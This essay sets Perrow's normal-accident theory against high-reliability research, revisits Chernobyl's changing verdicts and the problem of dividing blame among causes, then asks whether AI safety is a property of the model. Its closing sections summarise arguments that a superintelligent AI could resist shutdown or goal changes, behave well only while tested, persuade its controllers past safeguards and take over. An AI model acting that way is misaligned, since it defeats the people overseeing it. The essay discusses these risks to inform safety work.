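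## Accidents blamed on the machine or the organisation

After an industrial disaster, some experts usually blame the equipment and others blame the people who ran it. Perrow, a sociologist of organisations, set out the best-known theory that starts from the equipment in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Researchers at Berkeley, who began their fieldwork at about the same time, reached a more hopeful view by watching crews who handled dangerous equipment every day with few disasters.

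### Perrow's argument

Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. Each failure was minor on its own, but the operators couldn't see how the failures were connected.

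The first premise is that some systems have what Perrow calls interactive complexity. Their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, so no design team can check every combination of failures.

The second premise is about tightly coupled systems, in which a change in one part quickly changes others and people have little time to think. Operators of a reactor that is losing water, for example, may have only minutes to respond. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the department can move the class to next week.

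Perrow's third premise is that no organisation can meet the demands of tight coupling and complexity at once. Tight coupling requires central control, with drilled responses and immediate obedience, because there is no time for discussion. But in a complex system, the people closest to the equipment need freedom to investigate a strange reading and improvise.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
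|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Post office: either form of control works | Dam: central control works |
| Complex interactions | University: local control works | Nuclear plant: needs both forms at once |

Systems in the last cell will therefore have what Perrow calls normal accidents. He calls them normal because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. He compares them to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

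Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Perrow concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whose accidents could be catastrophic, but keep and improve less dangerous systems such as chemical plants.

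Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept most of what Perrow says about backup devices but think he overlooked other remedies. Engineers can remove a hazardous material, as in inherently safer design, or make a system simpler and less tightly coupled. They can also limit the harm from accidents they haven't foreseen. A shipbuilder can add lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink. Perrow's argument is therefore stronger against a particular reactor design than against nuclear power in general.

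We also can't tell from the premises how often accidents will happen. Any machine with some fixed chance of failing each year will eventually fail if people keep running it. A reactor that melts down once in a million years and one that does so once in fifty are both bound to have an accident in this sense, but a government might reasonably accept the first and close the second.

### What the Berkeley researchers saw

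Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began the opposing research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the management of electricity grids, largely by spending time with the people who did the work. They called these high-reliability organisations.

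Accidents seem hard to avoid on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. Jets land on a short, moving runway close to fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is very young and will soon leave for other postings. The researchers found that rank governed routine work, but when the pace picked up, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who saw something wrong could stop a landing. If they are right, Perrow's third premise is too strong, because the same crew switched between central and local control as the situation required.

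Dulac and colleagues list four features that these researchers credited for the low accident rates:

- Leaders treat safety and performance as joint goals, and the whole organisation agrees on them.
- Staff share a culture of reliability, which lets managers delegate decisions without losing central control.
- The organisation learns from accidents and near misses.
- Backups are plentiful, including several people checking the same setting.

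Perrow distrusts the last feature most. But a second sailor who checks the tension of a landing cable is a different kind of backup from a piece of metal inside a reactor, and one could help while the other does harm.

Roberts had proposed that an organisation counts as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous business passes this test, since one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They also point out that landing on an aircraft carrier has a higher accident rate than many other risky activities, and that the carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Few companies can treat safety as their main purpose in this way, because they have something to sell.

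Their most important objection is that the organisations studied were not tightly coupled or interactively complex, so their safety is not evidence against Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how one sector can affect another, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle, which had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle or would leave it relying on a backup. At any time, its managers had over 3,000 waivers in force for these components, each allowing flights with a possible problem unresolved.

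This objection is weaker against later work. Paul Schulman, a colleague of the Berkeley group, studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and nuclear plants are Perrow's own main example. The air traffic case also supports Perrow less clearly than it might seem, because he himself thought that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. Organisations therefore partly determine how complex and tightly coupled a system is. A society with enough capacity may make a dangerous system safer by redesigning it as well as by running it carefully.

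### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because it should have been an easy case for the optimists. The armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever gone off by mistake. Evidence that they had still come close to disaster would support Perrow's theory.

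Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

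A second case shows how a backup can create a danger. The air force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, to report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968, one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles away. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Commanders could have mistaken a nuclear explosion near the station for the start of a Soviet attack.

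In *Limits of safety*, an abstract of his argument, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations can't become as safe as they hope. Extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so one event disables several. Tight coupling spreads failures quickly. And members of an organisation have their own interests, which limit what they learn from near misses. The third reason is mostly Sagan's addition to Perrow, and it has nothing to do with the weapons, because people in any line of work have a motive to hide a mistake if they fear for their careers.

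Sagan sided with Perrow, but his evidence can be read both ways. No nuclear weapon exploded by accident, so an optimist can say that the safeguards worked, including the officer in the car. La Porte also objected that his group had described how some organisations work and had never offered a rival theory that promised safety. UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) quotes a passage from Sagan in which one school holds that "extremely safe operations are possible" and the other that serious accidents are inevitable. Both claims would be true of a system that has one accident in ten thousand years.

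Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence for one theory over the other. Suppose one theory implies a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and the other a 1 in 100 chance. Fifty years without a catastrophe would have a 95% probability under the first and a 61% probability under the second. Someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should then favour the first by only about 3 to 2.

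Accidents don't settle whether the technology or the organisation is to blame, because each side can reclassify them. If a respected organisation has a disaster, its admirers can say it had stopped being highly reliable. On the other side, MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of Perrow's book, counted Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as perfect confirmations of his warnings. Perrow later wrote in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* that Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because the term applies only where everyone tries very hard to be safe. Inquiries nearly always find somebody who didn't try very hard. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that even Three Mile Island doesn't qualify, since managers had ignored warnings from earlier incidents.

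Dulac and colleagues would rather compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. That would be a fairer test for chemical plants or airlines, which have enough accidents to count, but no such data will ever exist for nuclear war.

### Chernobyl in 1986 and in 1992

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. Four months later, Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That account was the basis for the group's first report, *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1.

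The Soviet experts attributed the accident to an unlikely coincidence of rule violations by the operators and by those who had authorised the test. The group found this plausible and didn't look for alternatives, though it warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. INSAG-1 put most of the blame on the crew, but it also recognised that the reactor's physics had made the power surge possible. Its first recommendation was that plants should be as invulnerable as possible to operator error.

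After two Soviet committees re-examined the accident, the group withdrew or qualified several of the charges against the operators in a revised report, INSAG-7, published as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

| What the group believed in 1986 | What it concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
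| Disconnecting the emergency cooling system broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so, and it did not affect the accident |
| The crew disabled an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The crew withdrew too many control rods | This did break the rules, but the crew did not know how dangerous it was and had no convenient display to warn them |

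The verdict changed mainly because of two facts about the design. In the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type used at Chernobyl, water cools the fuel and absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction can speed up and boil more water. With nearly all the control rods out, this feedback overwhelmed the effects that normally hold the power steady.

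The other fact concerned the rods, which operators drop into the core to shut the reactor down. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod began to fall, the graphite displaced this water, which briefly sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. The emergency shutdown therefore probably helped to destroy the reactor, although the group says nobody may ever know for certain.

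The Soviet experts hadn't mentioned the rods in 1986. Outside analysts, mostly in the West, came to suspect the rods when they had trouble simulating a surge as violent as the one in the Soviet account. Soviet experts acknowledged the problem in 1987. It then emerged that engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered it in 1983. The chief designer had told the other plants about it and promised to correct it, but made no changes. People seem to have assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

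A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had revealed weaknesses in the RBMK design, but the staff at Chernobyl didn't know what had caused that accident. Soviet authorities had approved the design although it failed to meet many of their own requirements, and the regulator was too weak to resist pressure for more electricity.

The group still thought the operators had acted badly. When they couldn't get the reactor to the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and went ahead at 200. The group also says it "does not retract INSAG-1", except for the parts that the new report corrects. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, thought INSAG-7 was still too hard on the crew. He had an obvious interest in the verdict, but he also knew the plant well. Writing in the trade magazine NEI, he disputed the claim that a high flow of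 coolant had caused boiling right at the bottom of the core. He had told the IAEA in 1987 that this claim was wrong.

Between the two reports, blame increased on both the reactor's design and the Soviet institutions responsible for it, although people often describe the change only as a shift of blame from the operators to the machine. The evidence about the rods counts heavily against the Soviet nuclear industry as well as the machine, because officials knew about the fault for three years and didn't fix it. The group concluded that the physics of the reactor had made the accident possible and that the accident had come from a poor safety culture throughout Soviet design, operation and regulation.

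The repairs after Chernobyl also addressed both the machine and the organisation. According to the IAEA, engineers reduced the effect of steam on the reaction, made the shutdown faster and added a reading of the rod margin to the control room. Operators then needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection. Other RBMK reactors ran for more than twenty years afterwards in Russia and Lithuania, so the design's worst features in 1986 could be changed without defeating its purpose.

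### Whether blame comes in shares

Responsibility for an accident can't always be divided into a percentage due to the design and a percentage due to the institution. Suppose that a hazardous design in a weak institution causes 40 deaths, and that either a safer design or a better institution alone would have cut the toll to 4. Each change would have prevented 36 deaths, or 90%, so treating these percentages as shares of the blame gives a total of 180%.

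The two counts overlap because at least 32 of the deaths required both the bad design and the weak institution. Either fix alone would have prevented those deaths, so we counted them under both.

Epidemiologists know this problem well. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give made-up rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people a year:

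| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate would fall from 12 to 3 if they had never smoked, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. It would fall from 12 to 4 if they had never drunk, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two shares add up to 142%, and the total can grow without limit as more causes are included.

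The explanation uses a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. He pictured a complete set of conditions for a case of disease as a pie, in which each slice is a component cause. The disease occurs when the pie is complete, and removing any slice prevents that case. A disease can have several pies, and one cause can be a slice in many of them. If a death at our imaginary plant required both a bad design and a careless manager, it is wholly attributable to each, in the sense that removing either one would have prevented it.

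The percentages of harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a single case can need more than one cause. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposure at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet and alcohol and replied that there wasn't enough left over. The 40% may well have been too high, but their argument didn't show this, because a worker's cancer can need both asbestos and cigarettes. Similarly, even if bad management caused 90% of accidents, the technology could have caused more than 10%.

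Rothman and Greenland also suggest that people pick out one cause because it acts last. We say that the switch turned on the light, though the bulb, the wiring and the power supply were just as necessary, because they are usually in place already. The operators at Chernobyl likewise acted in the final hours, while the control rods had been faulty for years.

### Comparing cases instead

The biologist Richard Lewontin made the argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974). He asks us to imagine two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks to find how much of the wall each man built. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be a meaningless way to divide the credit.

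In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober used physics to explain when we can say how much each cause contributes to an effect. If gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, each adds the same amount to its acceleration whether or not the other is present. Genes and environment don't generally combine like that, and neither do hazards and institutions, if the multiplicative formula for risk is even roughly right.

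Statisticians get round this by explaining the differences between cases instead of any one case. They might ask how much of the variation in accidents between plants goes with differences in design and how much with differences in management. Lewontin's objection is that the answer holds only for the plants in the sample. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with chickens whose legs turn yellow only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think yellow legs are genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed will think they are due to diet.

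Whether accidents seem to come from the machine or the organisation can depend on which reactors an inspector compares. An inspector who visits ten companies with the same reactor will find that differences in safety correspond to differences in management, while one who visits a single company with ten kinds of reactor will find that they correspond to differences in design. Both could be right about their own sample, but neither could tell from it what would happen if every company bought a different reactor.

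A cause that explains a large share of the variation also isn't necessarily the right one to act on. Lewontin points out that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still change completely when the environment does. The usual example is the inherited disorder phenylketonuria, since a special diet can prevent the brain damage it causes. Similarly, even if all the differences in accident rates between plants came from their designs, new management might still prevent most of the accidents.

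The shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose a plant has two faults, either of which would have destroyed it on its own. Fixing one wouldn't have prevented the accident, so the earlier method gives each fault 0%. The advisory group thought Chernobyl might have been partly like this. A failed pump or a broken fuel channel could have set off much the same explosion even if the rods had not contributed, and the group asked whether it mattered which weakness had been the actual cause.

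### The Shapley value

Some analysts want shares that add up to exactly 100%, and several rules produce them. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It works by removing the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of removing each cause.

In the cancer example, removing smoking first prevents 9 of the 12 cases, and removing alcohol afterwards prevents 2 more. In the other order, removing alcohol prevents 8 and removing smoking prevents 3. Smoking's share is the average of 9 and 3, which is 6, and alcohol's is the average of 8 and 2, which is 5. The remaining case would have occurred anyway.

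Other rules also give a total of 100%. One could divide the 11 preventable cases in proportion to the extra cases each habit causes alone, 3 for smoking and 2 for drinking. Or one could give the interaction its own entry, as Lee and Wu (2023) prefer in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*. The last row below shows the simplest version of this.

| Rule | Smoking | Alcohol | The two together | Neither |
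|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50% | 42% | none | 8% |
| In proportion to separate effects | 55% | 37% | none | 8% |
| Interaction listed separately | 25% | 17% | 50% | 8% |

All three rows describe the same people and the same cancers. If each fix cuts the 40 deaths by nine-tenths, whether or not the other is made, making both would leave 0.4. The Shapley value then divides the preventable deaths equally between the design and the institution. Listing the interaction separately attributes 9% of the deaths to the design alone, 9% to the institution alone, 81% to the combination and 1% to neither.

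The case for the Shapley value is H. P. Young's 1985 proof that it is the only rule that meets three conditions, as *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) explains. The shares must add up to the whole. Causes that contribute equally to every combination must get equal shares. And a cause's share must not fall if its contribution to every combination stays the same or grows. The rule in the second row of the table fails the last condition.

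The proof assumes that the whole has parts, because the first condition requires it. The paper says openly that this condition expresses its aim. The second condition assigns half of the deaths that needed both the design and the institution to each, because neither accounts for them alone. These conditions are reasonable for dividing a bill, and accountants use the Shapley value to divide shared costs. A court that has to make several companies pay for one injury also needs a rule, and may have good reasons to charge more to the company that knew about the danger. But such a rule only determines who pays and doesn't measure anything further about how the injury happened.

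The result also depends on how the analyst counts the causes. If an accident happens only when a design is faulty and an institution is careless, the Shapley value gives each a half share. When the analyst instead lists the institution as two causes, the managers and the regulator, either of whom could have prevented the accident, each of the three causes gets a third. The design's share has dropped although nothing about the plant has changed.

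### What a change would achieve

We can work out what a particular change would achieve, given everything else, without a rule for dividing blame. At the imaginary plant, a safer design would save 36 lives if the institution stays weak, but only 3.6 if the institution has already improved. If the owners can afford only one of the two changes, and each would work as expected, they should make the cheaper one.

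The phrase "given everything else" can hide a good deal of disagreement about whether a reform will last. Suppose there is an even chance that the improved institution will return to its old habits before it prevents any deaths. The expected toll after the reform is then 22, halfway between 4 and 40, while a safer design would still leave 4. People who agree about every death so far will therefore see little difference between the two changes if they trust the reform to last, but will insist on the new design if they don't.

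## Whether safety is a property of an AI model

An AI company can make a product safer by changing the model or by changing what surrounds it, much as a plant's owners can replace a reactor or run it better. The model is the trained network that turns a request into an answer. The company surrounds it with software that filters requests, keeps records and suspends accounts. Outside the company, people use the answers, and those uses affect other people. Companies have put much of their effort into the model. They train it to refuse harmful requests and, before release, pay experts to attack it, a practice called red teaming.

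Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in March 2024 that this emphasis is mistaken. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they say that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningful only if it specifies where people will use the model. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

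### The phishing email

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person using public information. But such an email may contain only a reminder that a project is due and a request to open the attachment, as many ordinary emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model, so the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails.

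Suppose a model receives a million requests for persuasive emails, and 1,000 come from phishers whose requests look like everyone else's. If it refuses nine requests in ten, it blocks 900 phishing emails and 899,100 honest ones. A mail scanner at the receiving end can examine the links in each email. If it catches 90% of the phishing emails and wrongly blocks one honest email in a thousand, it also stops 900 phishing emails but blocks only 999 honest ones.

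Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty with biological weapons. They say that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells in a laboratory without catching the disease, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions about those steps concern general biology. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate news summary and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading stories increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A student cheating on homework may also ask exactly what an adult learner would ask.

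The argument is weaker when the purpose of a request is clear from its content. Someone who asks for an email in the name of a particular bank, with a link that only resembles the bank's, has given the model a lot of context. Being sure that a model helps no bioterrorist is also a very high standard. A developer could make a model refuse only the questions that hardly anyone except a weapon-maker would ask. This wouldn't stop every attacker, but it would inconvenience few biologists. Narayanan and Kapoor show that complete protection would restrict legitimate use too much, but partial protection may still be worth having.

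### The exceptions

They grant two exceptions even for misuse. The first is sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. The second is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and can reproduce.

The first version of the essay used a different example, intimate images of people who have not consented. A reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented, and Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example in a footnote. They still think it is reasonable for developers to block all nude images.

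| Request | Does the request show whether the result is harmful? | Cost of refusing all such requests |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive email | Seldom | Very high |
| Help with laboratory biology | Seldom | High |
| Nude image of an adult | Seldom | Low enough for many developers |
| Sexual image of a child | Yes | None |

A model usually can't tell whether the person in a nude image consented, just as it usually can't tell whether an email will be used for phishing. It still makes sense for the model to refuse all requests for nude images, because people would lose less than if it refused to write emails. Safeguards in the model can therefore be useful even when it lacks context.

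Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against most misuse belong where the attacker uses the model's output. Email scanners and lists of known malicious sites, for example, already work against human phishers. They also want companies to review whole accounts after the fact, because an analyst can judge intent better from hundreds of requests than a model can from one. In their view, red teams should give early warning of what attackers can now do, so that others can prepare. They prefer outside red teams, since a developer has little reason to look for dangers it can't fix.

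### Cullen O'Keefe's reply

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some of their points were important and others wrong. He thinks safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that the model is sometimes a sensible place to intervene. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or the place of use, and finding the best place takes skill. He considers blanket statements that rule out either kind of measure unhelpful.

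O'Keefe discusses where to act, which is a different question from what a danger depends on. The death toll at Bhopal depended on the crowded housing nearby, but a smaller tank may still have been the best remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this. They say that aligning and testing models is not useless, so their position is closer to O'Keefe's than the two titles suggest.

The case for making the model itself safer is probably strongest when a developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The only safeguards left are those built into the model, and a skilled user can often remove them with further training. A developer could apply Trevor Kletz's rule, "what you don't have can't leak," by never giving the model the dangerous ability.

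### The argument a year later

Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In the essay's example, the phishing email is one step in a larger attack. The attacker searches social media for a company's employees, picks those who have revealed personal details, emails each of them, and uses the passwords they give up to get into accounts. A model could help with several of these tasks without receiving anything that looks malicious, because the attack exists only in the code the attacker uses to combine them.

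They argue that trying to fix this by giving the model more context, for example by letting it read the user's files, would make things worse. It would violate the principle of least privilege, by which security engineers give each part of a system access only to what it needs, and it would create a new way to steal private data.

They also worry that if developers train models not to look for flaws in software, the people who repair software will lose a useful tool, while determined attackers can train their own models. A government could more plausibly do this than a petty criminal, unless the criminal can download a model nearly as good.

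### How much of the risk could be in the model

The terms from disaster research show that much AI risk lies outside the model, whichever view of safety one takes. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) divide this risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Their example of high exposure is the recommender system, which chooses the videos, music or advertisements that a person sees online. It may do little harm to any one user, but it reaches almost everybody. The greater worry with a program that detects skin cancer is its hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. With robots that look after older people or teach children, they are most concerned about the users' vulnerability.

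Exposure to a technology can change enormously while the technology hardly changes. Zanotti and colleagues say ChatGPT was a modest technical step when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, since the company had adapted an existing model for conversation. But it was free and easy to use, and it had a million users in five days.

They find general-purpose systems much harder to assess. One language model can give a wrong diagnosis, misjudge the stock market or write malicious software, so they call it a multi-hazard system. They also call it experimental, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's term for technologies that people have too little experience with to estimate the risks in advance. Nobody can list all the uses before release, and although investigators can explain an accident afterwards, their findings may be a poor guide to the next use. Much of the risk would have to go under "other"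 in Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios, with little evidence about its probability.

Zanotti and colleagues suggest keeping such systems out of critical work at first and releasing them to a limited number of users. They admit that some risks appear only when a whole society uses a system, so a small, safe trial may miss them.

### Joining the two kinds of assessment

Safety engineers have usually assessed a product in the setting where it is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety and call work on a model's general abilities upstream safety. They show why the setting matters with the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit its force. In the factory it mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need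 to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

Car makers already try to assess some components apart from any particular car. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or in several other arrangements. Analysing all the arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

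Testers get past some models' safeguards in tens of percent of attempts, whereas engineers in other fields may allow no more than one unsafe failure per million hours. Whether the AI figure is acceptable depends on the setting. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. If the company suspends the account after two attempts, the chance falls to 36% with the same model.

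McDermid and colleagues propose combining both kinds of assessment in a modular safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. One module would cover the general-purpose model, and others would cover the version adapted for a purpose and the system around it. Upstream testers would report how a model tends to go wrong, and downstream engineers would work out the consequences in their own setting. For instance, if a model does badly on unfamiliar data, engineers who want to take a self-driving car from France to Germany would check whether the road signs differ. McDermid and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how to translate such general faults into particular hazards.

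One kind of safety case, the inability argument, would make safety a property of the model itself. The developer argues that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. That is easy to believe of a program that only sorts photographs of cats, at least if the unacceptable outcome is a catastrophe. The argument becomes harder to make as models improve. McDermid and colleagues doubt that it can be strong unless people understand how the model works internally, and they think such understanding is unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models.

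Accidents can also come from how people respond to a model that works as designed. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) multiply Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios by a number for how well the AI, its operators and their organisation fit together. The number is above 0 and at most 2, and values above 1 raise the risk. Their example is refuelling with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system predicts whether leaking gas will become flammable within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Extra software that monitors the AI and checks its data lowers the risk in the usual equation, but the new factor can offset some of that reduction if the operators have no training or the company puts speed before safety.

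The upper limit of 2 seems arbitrary, since a badly run plant could be ten times as dangerous as a good one. Analysts may also count the same weakness twice, because the probability of an accident should already include the chance that an operator ignores a warning. But Flehmig and colleagues are right that analysts who list only component failures will leave this out.

### Why it might not matter who builds superintelligence

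The phishing argument depends on a person who has a harmful purpose and hides it from the model. In cases of misalignment, the AI system itself pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this would be fatal in a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people in every kind of ability. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them work, gives the reasoning in detail. It has four premises:

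1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
2. An AI that can complete long and difficult projects will pursue goals persistently and work around obstacles.
3. With present methods, developers can't reliably choose those goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to kill everyone, and would have reason to.

For the first premise, MIRI cites the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computer chips is easier than growing a bigger brain.

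The second premise doesn't require an AI to have feelings. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, and MIRI thinks any system that manages a long project in an unpredictable world will need the same persistence. People who try to shut such a system down or change its goals would then be obstacles to almost any goal it had.

The third premise rests on how developers make modern AI. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, but very different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. MIRI's analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that was useful until people invented junk food. Developers normally correct such faults by trial and error, but with a superintelligence the first serious error could leave them no chance to try again. Tests may not help, because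 an AI's behaviour when it has no chance of seizing power is poor evidence of what it would do if it had the chance.

For the fourth, MIRI argues that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and that people depend on air, water and land that an AI could put to other uses. It pictures the AI as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, completing about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but doesn't think the delay would be enough to save us.

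If all four premises are true, the builder's character makes no difference, because a well-meaning company and a dictator who used the same methods would be equally unable to choose the AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest" (*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, in the book's online supplement).

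Their claim is more limited than the book's title. The book's central sentence, quoted in a Lawfare review, covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. MIRI expects that safer ways to build AI exist in principle, and thinks governments could avert the disaster by halting development until someone finds them. It therefore claims that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever might realistically build it in the near future, not that the danger is inseparable from superintelligence.

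The argument also relies on facts about those builders. MIRI supports the third premise partly by arguing that AI companies are not treating the problem seriously and that too few experts could tell a good solution from a bad one. A developer who recognised this and stopped would avoid the outcome, so the builder's willingness to stop does matter. MIRI replies that when a cautious project stops, a reckless one can continue.

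On the same online page, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who, they say, neglected careful manuals for a well-understood machine. This resembles the Soviet account of 1986, parts of which the international advisory group had rejected by 1992, so the comparison is weaker than they suggest. But if people could run a reactor for years while misunderstanding it, that gives little comfort about AI.

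### Defences outside a misaligned model

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a 2025 essay that the main defences against misalignment also lie outside the model. A system that tries to break into a power station meets the same security whether it is pursuing its own ends or a criminal's. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capability to keep growing, but think people can limit power by restricting access, monitoring what systems do and keeping important decisions in human hands.

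Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to discover bad systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. But a system that behaved well only during tests would pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. McDermid and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data may share the same faults, which is a reason for caution about using one to check the other.

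The two sides disagree most about how far AI will surpass people who have AI to help them. MIRI thinks the margin will be wide, and adds that a superintelligence could try many ways of taking over at once and would need only one to work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the margin will be small in most areas. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters because an AI could get past a safeguard by persuading the person who controls it. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result makes the prediction harder to rely on but doesn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted.

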